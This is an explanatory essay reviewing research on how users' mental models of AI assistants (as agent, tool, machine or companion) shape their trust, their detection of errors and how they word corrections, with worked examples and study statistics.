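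In another experiment, 57 people used a chatbot that varied in two kinds of empathy. They trusted it about half a point more when it recognised their feelings. When it appeared to share those feelings, they found it more human but didn't trust it more. Trusting a more competent chatbot is sensible, so these people may have been judging well. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed a competent-sounding chatbot getting a fact wrong.

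Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, studied both what people did with advice and what they said about it. Their 410 participants answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. They also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence and ten related to experience. The ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

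People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice much more often, while those who credited it with more experience took it slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an AI with emotions as volatile or biased, at least as a source of facts. People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general, which fits the usual worry about anthropomorphism, but they were no more likely to take its advice.

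It is tempting to read the result for intelligence as evidence of over-reliance, but the design rules that out. The advice did not come from ChatGPT. The researchers had taken it from people who answered the same questions earlier, so it was right 62.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants' own first answers (62.7%). Each question had two options, so whenever a participant and the advice disagreed, one of them had to be right. They disagreed on 38.6% of questions. If *q* is the share of those disagreements in which the participant was right, then

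0.627 − 0.625 = 0.386 × *q* − 0.386 × (1 − *q*)

which gives *q* ≈ 0.503. Each disagreement was effectively a coin toss. Someone who always switched would finish with 62.5% right, and someone who never switched would finish with 62.7%. Participants who thought ChatGPT intelligent therefore accepted more wrong advice and more right advice in nearly equal measure. Their over-reliance rose while their under-reliance fell, and neither they nor the sceptics gained or lost much by it.

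Participants could have gained accuracy only by switching when the other answer was right. They switched in 58% of disagreements, and their average accuracy rose from 62.7% to 63.1%. This implies that about 51% of the switches were to the right answer, so few participants can have had much idea when to switch. The people who deferred to ChatGPT were acting on a reasonable belief. The real ChatGPT would presumably know that Germany has more people than Colombia, and they could not have known that the answers came from other members of the public.

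### Machine, tool or companion

A correlation also doesn't show whether the belief causes the behaviour. Chen and colleagues could test this because they randomly assigned people to watch either no video or a video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos, each under five minutes long, made different claims about language models, whereas the articles Hou and colleagues used differed only in wording. The companion video compared talking to a language model to "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you".

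In the first study, 470 American adults who knew little about AI rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Companion-video viewers gave higher ratings than everyone else:

| Average rating (1–7) | Companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
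| Physiological capacities, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the companion video mentioned. But 2.15 is near the bottom of the scale, so even people who had just heard a language model compared to a caring friend mostly doubted that it had an emotional life.

The companion video also did not make people trust language models more. Trust in the models' outputs was highest after the tool video, at 4.77 out of 7, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.31, with the other two groups in between. Tool framing therefore did not appear to make users more cautious, though part of the gap may come from the scripts. The tool video gave tips for getting useful responses and ended by mentioning "reliable information", whereas the companion video ended with the importance of knowing "when we can trust them". Compared with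 people who saw no video, viewers of the tool and machine videos also felt more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted.

In a second study nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to a new sample of 604 people and tested their behaviour. Each person answered eight obscure questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to get from the mouth to the stomach. Each question came with an answer of about 100 words from an invented language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right and half were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones also contradicted themselves. One answer stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the government has completely banned diving there, and then that licensed companies run dives.

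The videos made no significant difference to how often people agreed with Theta overall. The figures ran from 74% after the tool video to 77% after the companion video, with the machine video and no video in between. The researchers had expected a larger effect. They did find one for answers that contradicted themselves:

| Agreed with Theta | Consistent answers | Self-contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|
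| All participants | 85% | 62% |
| Machine-video viewers | 87% | 57% |

Everyone agreed less with the contradictory answers, but agreement dropped by 30 points among people who watched the machine video, compared with 23 points across the whole sample. The tool video had no such effect. The experiment doesn't support advice to present assistants as "just tools", because the difference came from explaining the machinery.

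Viewers of the machine video accepted consistent answers at least as readily as other participants did, so they had not simply become more distrustful. They distinguished more sharply between coherent and incoherent answers, but in this experiment coherence was unrelated to correctness. Theta was right exactly half the time whether its answers were consistent or contradictory, and participants as a whole got about 45% of the questions right in either case. Rejecting more of the contradictory answers would therefore have meant rejecting about as many right answers as wrong ones. Consistent wrong answers, which are the dangerous kind, were no less persuasive after the machine video.

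Looking for contradictions is probably more useful outside the experiment than in it. If an answer contradicts itself, at least one of its statements is false, so there is something to correct even when the main conclusion is right. If the charity's summary had given one figure for spending in its first paragraph and another in its third, a reader looking for contradictions would have noticed. She would still have missed the invented grant, which contradicted nothing else in the summary.

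It isn't clear why the machine video had this effect. The video explained that a language model builds its text by choosing one probable word after another, and that the same input can therefore produce different outputs. One guess is that someone who knows this might take a contradiction as a sign that the model has no consistent answer, while another reader would assume it was an isolated mistake. All three videos covered how language models learn from data, and the tool video mentioned that their output is partly random, but only the machine video explained how they choose each word. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of thinking of the assistant as a machine from the effect of knowing more about how it works.

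In the second study, people who thought language models were smarter agreed with Theta more often, while beliefs about emotion had no clear relation to agreement. Colombatto and colleagues found much the same split. The companion video made people think language models were smarter, so it is puzzling that its viewers did not agree with Theta noticeably more often.

The effect is probably too small to detect. Each extra point on the seven-point scale for cognitive capacities was associated with odds of agreeing about 1.18 (e^0.163) times as high. In the first study, the companion video raised those ratings by about half a point. Even if the belief caused the agreement, that increase would multiply the odds by only about 1.09, moving a person from 75% agreement to a little under 77%. With about 150 people per video, a difference that small would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

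A few minutes with the unreliable assistant also weakened this belief, apparently undoing part of the videos' effect. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated language models after working with Theta gave them 5.4 for cognitive capacities, compared with 5.8 from those who had not yet used it. The tool group showed a similar drop.

### An agent to be wary of

The companion in these experiments is friendly, but people can also distrust an assistant because they see it as an agent. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes an early experiment with language models that showed this in 2023. Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues asked 310 people to spend about half an hour with a chatbot for mental health support. They told one group that it cared about its users, another that it would try to deceive them, and a third that it had no motives. Half of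 each group used GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a much simpler program from the 1960s.

Among people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 79% of those told that it had no motives and 44% of those told that it was manipulative. All three groups used the same programs, but people told that the chatbot was caring rated it higher for mental health advice. They also wrote to it more warmly, which made its replies warmer, and the effect grew as the conversation went on.

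The caring and manipulative descriptions both gave the assistant intentions, but they moved trust in opposite directions. Thinking of an assistant in a human role can likewise raise or lower trust, depending on the role. Karim was misled by the kind of colleague he had in mind. If he had thought of his assistant as a junior colleague with a history of making things up, he would have looked for the grant in the accounts.

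The lower marks from suspicious users are not evidence of better judgement, however, because MIT News reports no test of whether these users were quicker to spot bad advice. Some of them may even have received worse replies because they wrote in a more hostile way, and those replies would have reinforced their suspicion.

### Whether sceptics catch more errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants were asked whether the value was correct. Every item had a definite right answer, and the researchers had written the values themselves so that they could control the errors. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation.

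People with less favourable attitudes towards AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues consider this one of their most important findings, and the link remained after they adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But the sceptics also rejected more correct values. Four of the seven scored values were wrong, so a tendency to reject more values, whether right or wrong, could explain at least part of their higher accuracy.

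Suppose a sceptic is no better at spotting errors than anyone else but rejects an extra 10% of the values, right and wrong alike. On this test, her accuracy would change by

0.10 × 4/7 − 0.10 × 3/7 ≈ +0.014,

a gain of about 1.4 percentage points. With an assistant that made only one mistake in 20, the same habit would change it by

0.10 × 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.95 = −0.09,

a loss of 9 points. Real discernment may explain some of the sceptics' advantage as well, but the result does not justify choosing sceptics to check an assistant that is usually right. Checkers who reject good work also create more of it, since someone has to redo what they rejected. And where a missed error is very costly, that may be a price worth paying.

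These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so people who dislike automation may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure. Those people also did not necessarily think of the AI as a tool or a machine, since a person can be sceptical of an AI because she thinks it is either a crude program or a cunning one.

Attitudes also seem to matter more than a few early impressions. The first three values, which did not count towards the score, were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the remaining seven. Similarly, participants in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment who happened to get more accurate advice were no more willing to accept it. People in both experiments had little to learn from because they never found out for certain which answers were wrong, and this is often true of people who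 use an assistant at work.

Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected the one shown. These participants made fewer corrections, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the gain disappeared in the fuller statistical model. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no difference.

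The kind of error mattered far more than any of this. Participants caught 82% of the values with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In one table, the AI's value was right, but to see this participants had to know that there are two ways to count the emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% accepted the value. A sceptic who didn't know this would have been more likely than a trusting person to get that table wrong.

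## Knowing how the assistant works and where it fails

Many of the people who checked emissions figures missed errors because they didn't know the rules of the subject. Someone who knows the subject well can still know very little about the assistant. An engineer might be able to explain how a language model chooses its next word without knowing whether it will add up a particular column correctly. A bookkeeper who has used the assistant every month might know that it often gets totals wrong, but not why. Both have useful mental models, but these seem to help at different steps of a correction.

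### Teaching people how a recommender works

The classic evidence for explaining to users how a system works is a 2012 music study by Kulesza and colleagues. Over five days, 62 people used an internet radio program called AuPair. Listeners started a station by naming an artist. They could then correct it by rating songs, saying that a song was too mellow, or telling the station to prefer or avoid music that fitted certain words. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on these controls. Half had another 15 minutes on how the program worked, including where it found its descriptions of artists and how it weighed the words in them.

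The program used a standard measure called tf-idf, which gives a word more weight if it is common in descriptions of one artist but rare in descriptions of others. Knowing this gives a listener a reason to choose "Merseybeat" over "oldies", which fits too many artists to steer the station as well.

People who had the extra lesson understood the program better, both immediately afterwards and five days later. Using the program did not measurably improve either group's mental model of it. But among listeners who had not had the lesson, confidence that they understood the program rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, almost level with the others.

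It is less clear that the lesson helped people steer the program. There is no right answer to what a station should play, so the researchers asked listeners how satisfied they were and whether adjusting the program had been worth the effort. The group that had the lesson was not significantly more satisfied, and neither were the people who understood the program best at the end. But people whose understanding improved most over the five days found the effort more worthwhile and spent less time adjusting the program. They also tended to be more satisfied, although this result fell just short of significance.

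These links were weak: improvement explained only about 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found the effort. The researchers also could not assign improvement at random, so people who enjoy tinkering might both learn more about the program and find tinkering more worthwhile. Kulesza and colleagues argue that learning came first, because greater improvement went with more adjustments only among people who had had the lesson. That is plausible, since the lesson gave them some knowledge to build on. But the researchers randomised only the lesson, which clearly improved understanding but did not clearly improve the playlists.

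### Correcting the reasons

Three years later, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, replaced the human tutor with on-screen explanations. In explanatory debugging, a program shows the user the reasons for each prediction, and the user corrects the reasons instead of just the prediction. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders after seeing only five examples of each.

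EluciDebug used a simple statistical method, so the researchers could show users almost everything it did. To score a folder, the program takes the folder's share of all the sorted messages and multiplies it by the probability of finding each word of the new message in that folder. It chooses the folder with the higher score. It estimates the probability of a word *w* in a folder *c* as

Pr(*w* | *c*) = (*p* + *F*) / (sum of all *p* + sum of all *F*)

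where *F* is how often the word has appeared in that folder, and the sums run over all the words the program uses. The number *p* is normally 1, and it prevents a word that the program has never seen in a folder from reducing the whole score to zero. EluciDebug showed each word as a pair of bars, one for each folder. Dragging a bar upwards raised *p*, as if the program had seen the word in that folder more often.

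In an invented example, the program uses 10 words and has counted 40 appearances of them in each folder. "Ice" has appeared once in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probability is (1 + 1) / (10 + 40) = 0.04 for hockey and (1 + 0) / (10 + 40) = 0.02 for baseball, so finding "ice" in a message only doubles the odds that it is about hockey. A user who knows that "ice" is a much stronger clue can raise its *p* for hockey from 1 to 9. Its probability for hockey becomes (9 + 1) / (18 + 40), or about 0.17, and "ice" now multiplies the odds by more than eight. To get the same result by sorting messages, she would have to find hockey messages with at least eight more appearances of "ice".

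In the experiment, 77 people had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. Forty of them had the explanations and the adjustable words. The other 37 used a version without either, and could correct the program only by labelling messages as hockey or baseball. F1 here measures how well the program sorted messages after people had corrected it:

| | Explanations and adjustable words | Labelling only |
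|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with a small set of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Gain in F1 per action, small set | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gain in F1 per action, every word | 0.97% | 0.65% |

People with the explanations did better with the small set of words that everyone saw during the experiment. When the researchers later recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages, the labelling group did better, because they had supplied almost four times as many examples. But they never did better when both groups had taken the same number of actions. So correcting the reasons was most useful when examples were scarce or people had little time to label them.

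The group with explanations also scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked. However, only that group could see a chart of important words, like the one in the prototype, during the test. Some of the gap may reflect what they could read off the chart.

The explanations and the controls also came together, so the experiment can't show which of them improved the sorting. Even if the labelling group had known how much "ice" mattered, they could only have looked for more messages that contained it. This limitation matters for chat assistants because they don't give users a bar to drag for each word. Someone who learns how a language model works can act on that knowledge mostly by changing what she writes to the assistant or which documents she gives it.

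### When the assistant errs

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish how a system works from when it errs. They call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. Formally, this is a function that takes a task and the system's answer and returns "true" if the answer is correct and "false" otherwise. A user's mental model of the boundary is her guess at that function. She may have to guess using different information from the system's. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips his medication when the hospital's records don't mention it.

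For an invented example, suppose Karim has 100 questions about the charity's accounts. The assistant gets 95% of the 80 questions about single entries right, but only 40% of the 20 questions about totals. Karim gets 70% of either type right when he works alone. The results depend on which answers he replaces with his own:

| What Karim does | Expected right answers |
|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 76 + 8 = 84 |
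| Answers everything himself | 56 + 14 = 70 |
| Answers only the totals himself | 76 + 14 = 90 |
| Answers 20 random questions himself | 67.2 + 14 = 81.2 |
| Answers the totals and 20 of the other questions himself | 57 + 28 = 85 |

Knowing where the assistant fails gets him six more right answers, although neither he nor the assistant has got any better at accounts. Being more suspicious in general doesn't produce the same gain, as the last two rows show.

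Now suppose the assistant made the same 16 errors but spread them evenly, so that it was right 84% of the time on both types of question. Knowing this would not help Karim decide which answers to replace, because he is right only 70% of the time on either type. One assistant can therefore be more useful to him than another with the same accuracy. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider this when choosing between models, and sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for errors that people can predict.

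An update can also make a good mental model obsolete. Suppose a new version of the assistant gets 90% of each type right, so accepting everything would now give Karim 90 right answers. If he keeps answering the totals himself, he gets 72 + 14 = 86. His result has fallen by four even though the assistant now gets six more answers right. Bansal and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which more accurate updates hurt people's results in this way. They recommend that developers try not to introduce new errors where users have learned to trust the system.

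### How well people learn the boundary

To find out whether people can learn an error boundary, Bansal and colleagues designed a game about a factory. An AI called Marvin told players whether each object on an assembly line was defective. Players could either accept its answer or press a button that worked out the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting its answer pays only when

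4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.8.

The researchers randomly generated the rule for which objects were defective, so players had no way to learn it and could earn money only by learning when Marvin, the AI assistant, made mistakes. In one version Marvin got every small circle wrong and everything else right. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took many rounds to realise that colour didn't matter.

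Most players improved with practice, but some boundaries were harder to learn than others. Players earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on only one. They also earned less when the objects had more visible features. Players still learned when Marvin got only 85% or 70% of the difficult objects wrong, as long as it made no mistakes on the others. But they hardly improved when it got 85% of the difficult objects and 15% of the ordinary ones wrong.

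Players also had less reason to learn that last boundary. Accepting Marvin's answer on an ordinary object earned 4 cents when Marvin was always right, but an average of 1 cent when Marvin was wrong 15% of the time (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). But an assistant that usually gets totals wrong and occasionally misreads a single entry has this kind of messy boundary, and people who use one at work often don't find out whether it was right, as players did after every round. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players, so their results probably make learning look easier than it is.

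*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that there is still little research on how different patterns of error affect people. Developers could test an assistant and tell users what they found, so that users don't have to learn by trial and error. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls these "behavior descriptions", which are details of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Karim's assistant could come with a note that it gets most totals wrong, and he could act on that without knowing anything about language models.

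Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)*, studied people who played a word-guessing game with an AI partner. Players who won more often also estimated its abilities better. Their better estimates may not have caused the wins, since players who win often may also see more of what the partner can do. Gero and colleagues divide a player's picture of the AI into how it behaves in general, what it knows about different topics, and how it arrives at individual guesses. They conclude that forming a good picture requires studying how the system behaves as well as understanding the technology.

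Developers can also adapt a system to users' existing expectations. Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction*, tested this with 63 people who needed information about claiming travel expenses. Participants had different expectations of how such a system works, and those with more accurate expectations had more successful conversations. One system always gave a single direct answer, and 35 of 62 conversations with it succeeded. Another led users through every step, and 26 of 56 succeeded. A third guessed from the user's first message which of these the user expected, and 50 of 62 succeeded. It also used a language model to interpret messages, while the others compared sentences for similarity, so some of its advantage may have come from interpreting messages more accurately.

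### Beliefs that carry over and change slowly

Users find it especially hard to learn where a chat assistant fails, because they use the same window for so many kinds of work. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to do ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures, in random order. In every round, participants either answered themselves or let an AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. They chose these rates to make the tasks clearly different, so the rates are weak evidence of how good current assistants are.

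People carried part of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues compare this with a rational user who would carry nothing over between unrelated tasks. That standard seems too strict, because the AI was the same throughout, and someone who has just watched it fail at grammar has some reason to doubt its travel plans. But the habit is risky if an assistant's skills are very uneven. A user who relies on its well-written letters may expect its arithmetic to be just as good.

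Within each task, people changed their minds in the right direction but too slowly. The researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence. In this experiment, the rule says that after seeing the *t*-th outcome a person's estimate should change by

(outcome − current estimate) / (*n* + *t*)

where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The number *n* measures how firmly the person held the original belief, expressed as a number of imagined past observations. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 70%, has an *n* of 4, and sees the AI get its first answer wrong. The estimate should change by (0 − 0.7) / 5 = −0.14, to 56%. Participants moved only about half as far on average, which would leave this person at 63%.

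The researchers worked out *n* by asking people beforehand how much one right or wrong answer would change their estimate. So participants changed their estimates less than they had said they would. People also acted on these estimates. They let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in their own ability.

People who scored higher on AI literacy expected the AI to be more accurate before they had seen it do anything. This suggests that knowing more about AI need not make people more cautious, though it doesn't show that literacy causes optimism.

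### A longer explanation and more errors

An experiment by Rismani and colleagues is the most direct test of whether explaining how an AI assistant works helps people correct it. In a laboratory, 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants each wrote a cover letter for a customer service job. Half watched a video of about four minutes on how to use the assistant. The other half watched one of about nine minutes that covered the same material and explained how the assistant worked. The researchers expected the longer video to help people write better letters and accept fewer faulty suggestions.

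Participants wrote in an ordinary text editor and pressed Tab when they wanted help. The assistant, which ran on an older OpenAI model, offered up to five continuations. The researchers had it rewrite two of the five, chosen at random, so that each contained one spelling or grammar mistake. Participants could ignore the suggestions, or accept one and edit it. They could also type instructions into a separate box to change what the assistant suggested. They had 15 minutes, or 20 if they asked for more time.

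People learned from the longer video. For example, 79% of those who watched it knew that the assistant filtered its suggestions before showing them, compared with 21% of those who watched the shorter one. But people who watched the longer video also made more language errors for the length of their letters, as counted by Grammarly, a commercial writing checker. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations, usually considered a moderate effect. People who watched the shorter video made about five errors per 300 words. If error rates varied to a similar extent in both groups, those who watched the longer one made about two more per 300 words.

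| | How to use it | How to use it and how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions with a planted error, per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Share of accepted suggestions with a planted error | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 65% | 69% |
| Share of the letter that participants typed themselves | 61% | 58% |
| Ease of use (1–5) | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The difference in the first row is statistically significant, but the difference in the second is not (*p* = 0.084). The second row is arguably the better measure of checking, because someone who accepts more suggestions will also tend to accept more faulty ones. Both groups took some care, since the faulty share of the suggestions they accepted was well below the 40% expected from choosing at random. All the participants noticed that the assistant made language mistakes.

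The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, accepted them, edited them or gave instructions. People who had watched the longer video seemed to write more descriptive instructions. One of them wrote "Emphasize and weave my roles in higher education, mental health, and clinician training", while someone in the other group wrote "highlight digital skills". But Rismani and colleagues describe this as a modest difference involving only several cases, and when they sorted all 315 instructions into types, they found no significant difference between the groups. Members of the research team rated the two groups' letters about equally relevant, clear and appropriate in tone.

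### How much the cover letters prove

The researchers predicted fewer errors after the longer video but found more. Their one-sided test is appropriate only for a result in the predicted direction. However, a two-sided test gives a *p*-value of about 0.025, so the difference would still be significant. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations.

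In the pilot study, the difference went in the opposite direction. Among its eight participants, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked were faulty, compared with 22% for the others. Eight people are too few to be evidence against the main result, but the researchers used the pilot to decide how many participants they needed, which led them to plan for a large effect. With 24 people in each group, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations and were less likely to detect a smaller one, so chance may have exaggerated the difference they found, as in the experiment with ALEX-3.

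A more serious problem is that, by chance, 67% of the people who watched the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who watched the longer one. When Rismani and colleagues adjusted for this, the difference in faulty suggestions accepted per word was no longer significant (*p* = 0.073). They don't report the same adjustment for errors in the finished letters, where it matters even more because participants typed about 60% of each letter themselves, so the total includes their own mistakes as well as the assistant's. The analyses of which suggestions people accepted were also exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons.

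If the effect is real, it could have several causes. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people trusted it too much. Consistent with this, participants found the assistant easier to use after the longer video, although that result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants may instead have concentrated on what the suggestions said and paid less attention to spelling. A nine-minute video might also be more tiring than a four-minute one. The music study had a similar flaw, since its extra lesson doubled the length of the tutorial.

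The video's content may also have mattered. It told people that the assistant filtered its suggestions, which could easily sound like quality control, but the filter removed duplicates and blocked content and did nothing about spelling. The researchers had also added a step that put mistakes into two of every five suggestions, and the video's listed contents don't include it. People could therefore understand everything the video taught and still not know about the step that produced the errors.

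They also could not have learned from experience which suggestions were likely to be wrong, because the assistant inserted errors into randomly selected suggestions. They could find the mistakes only by reading each suggestion carefully, and the explanation did not make that easier.

### Finding the error and knowing what to change

The experiments with music, sports messages and cover letters gave people different problems. A listener can hear that a song is wrong for her station without knowing anything about the program. Her difficulty is deciding what to do next, and knowing how the program weighs words helps her choose to try "Merseybeat" instead of "oldies". For a person writing a cover letter, the difficulty is noticing an error such as "I has" in a suggestion. Once she notices it, she knows how to fix it without an explanation of language models.

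Explaining a system may therefore help people steer it without improving their proofreading, and may even make their proofreading slightly worse. The evidence for both claims is modest. The music lesson did not clearly improve satisfaction, and the sports-message experiment gave people better controls along with the explanations. The cover-letter results might have been different if each group had included the same number of native speakers.

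Understanding how a system works can still help people notice errors when it lets them predict which errors to expect. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic. Drivers who understood how the system worked were better at overriding it when it became unsafe than drivers who knew only how to use the controls. Similarly, people who had watched the video about language models as machines were more likely than others to reject answers that contradicted themselves.

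The charity's summary contained one of these more predictable errors. A trustee who knows that a language model writes plausible text rather than simply copying facts from the accounts has a reason to look up the grant, even though the sentence thanking the foundation reads well. That knowledge gives her no reason to look for spelling mistakes, which language models rarely make. An experiment could test this by adding invented facts and misspellings to the same assistant's drafts and explaining to half the users how it works. If the explanation helps people find only the errors it leads them to expect, users who receive it should catch more of the invented facts than the other users, but no more of the misspellings.

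## Putting a correction into words

A user who has found an error can sometimes fix it herself, as Ruth did when she deleted the sentence about the grant. Otherwise she has to tell the assistant what to change. She might well do this differently if she thinks of the assistant as a colleague rather than a machine, but no experiment appears to have tested this directly. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to see the same assistant presented as either an agent or a tool, give everyone the same faulty draft, and score their corrections. The existing evidence is indirect and concerns how kindly people rate a computer, how they word their messages to one, and what stops them from giving it useful feedback.

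### Explaining to a colleague or operating a tool

Either framing could make a correction better or worse. Karim, who thinks of the assistant as a junior colleague, might write, "Thanks, this is really helpful! Could you have another look at the spending total? It should match what we agreed in March." He explains what the figure should match, which many users wouldn't bother to do. But the assistant was not at the March meeting, and the polite question leaves some doubt about whether the total is wrong. Ruth, who thinks of the assistant as a sort of spreadsheet, might type "fix spending total". That is clearly an instruction, but she doesn't give the right total or say where to find it.

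Ruth could instead have a reason to spell everything out, if she believes that a tool does only what its user enters. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes people trying AI agents, assistants that carry out whole tasks, for the first time. Many were unsure how much detail to give, and some thought they had to break a task into steps and have the agent do them one at a time. One participant expected to have to supply the source material for some slides and was surprised when the agent did the research itself. Another came to treat the agent "as if it were an administrative assistant". Participants seem to have given more detailed instructions when they saw the AI as a tool than when they saw it as an agent.

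How people explain an error may also affect how they correct it. The designers and developers interviewed for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* tended to attribute a tool's errors to its limitations or to misuse. People will probably reword a request if they think they misused the tool, and stop asking if they think it can't do the job.

The experiments on labels and explanations don't show whether agent framing makes a correction more specific. Managers were barely more willing to coach an AI employee than an AI tool, and people who had learned how a writing assistant worked seemed to give it slightly more descriptive instructions.

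### Politeness to computers

People tend to criticise someone more gently to their face than to a third party. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999) reports two studies of whether people do the same with computers. The first used text and the second used voice. In each, 30 people did a task with a computer and then evaluated that computer, either on the computer itself, on an identical one, or on paper. People who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably, and their ratings varied less. Results like these helped to establish the theory that "computers are social actors" (CASA), which holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers even though they know computers aren't people.

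Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text experiment with 132 people and left out the paper questionnaire. A desktop computer showed each participant 20 facts about American culture and then set a 12-question test. It told everyone that they had answered eight questions correctly, and it praised its own teaching. Participants then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. Heyselaar compared the ratings with those that Nass's group had reported in 1994:

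| Average rating of the computer | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 report (10 people per group) | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Heyselaar (74 and 58 people) | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The original difference was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a social effect, and the groups were very small. Heyselaar found no difference, in a sample large enough that a true difference above about a third of a standard deviation is unlikely.

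Oddly, though, both of Heyselaar's groups were as generous in their ratings as the supposedly polite group in the 1994 report. If people had simply stopped being polite to computers, we might expect the ratings given on the same computer to fall towards 4.5. Dutch participants in 2022 may just have liked the tutoring more than Stanford students did in the early 1990s. But Heyselaar also suggests that people now assume computers are connected, so they may have been polite on both machines in case their ratings reached the first one.

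Heyselaar's own explanation is that people treat a technology as social only while it is new. This would fit *One size fits all?*, which reports that people did not show robots the same consideration they showed humans. If Heyselaar is right, users should become blunter with chat assistants as they get used to them. But the tutor in the experiment called itself "this computer" and avoided any language that suggested a self, whereas a chat assistant says "I" and apologises. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a language model. Doing so would be useful because people who correct a chat assistant always give their criticism to the program that did the work, as the same-computer group did.

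In the experiment by Flathmann and colleagues, calling a language model a teammate made people write to it more warmly, but that doesn't show whether their messages were more or less precise.

A polite tone is probably not a problem in itself. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) tested five levels of politeness on five models in three languages. Polite messages got answers up to 11% better in English, but an assertive style worked better in Spanish and a deferential one in Hindi. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the link between tone and quality is not stable across generations of models. Karim's "thanks" probably does little harm, but it is a bigger problem if he is too polite to write that the total is wrong.

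### Choosing words for a machine

People also adjust their vocabulary to whoever they are talking to, which psychologists call alignment. If one person says "sofa", the other tends to say "sofa" too, even if she would normally say "couch". *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) discusses three explanations. Hearing a word may bring it to mind, whoever said it. The speaker may want to be liked, and insisting on a different word can seem like a criticism. Or she may want to be understood, and a word the other person has just used is a safe choice. For this reason, native English speakers sometimes adopt a learner's phrasing, such as "the chair that can go back and forth" for a rocking chair.

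These explanations predict different behavior when people talk to a computer. If people align because the words simply come to mind, they should align with a computer about as much as with a person. If they align to be liked, they have no reason to align more with a computer than with a person. If they align to be understood, they should align more with a computer, and most of all with one they think is limited.

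Branigan, Pickering and colleagues tested this in five experiments in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (2011). Participants and a partner took turns naming pictures and picking out the ones the other had named. The researchers told participants that the partner was a person or a computer, but the partner's responses were all scripted. People repeated the partner's words more often when they believed it was a computer, and more often with a computer described as less capable. This supports the third explanation. People's wording seems to have depended on how much they believed the partner could understand, which is a separate question from whether they saw it as a colleague or a tool.

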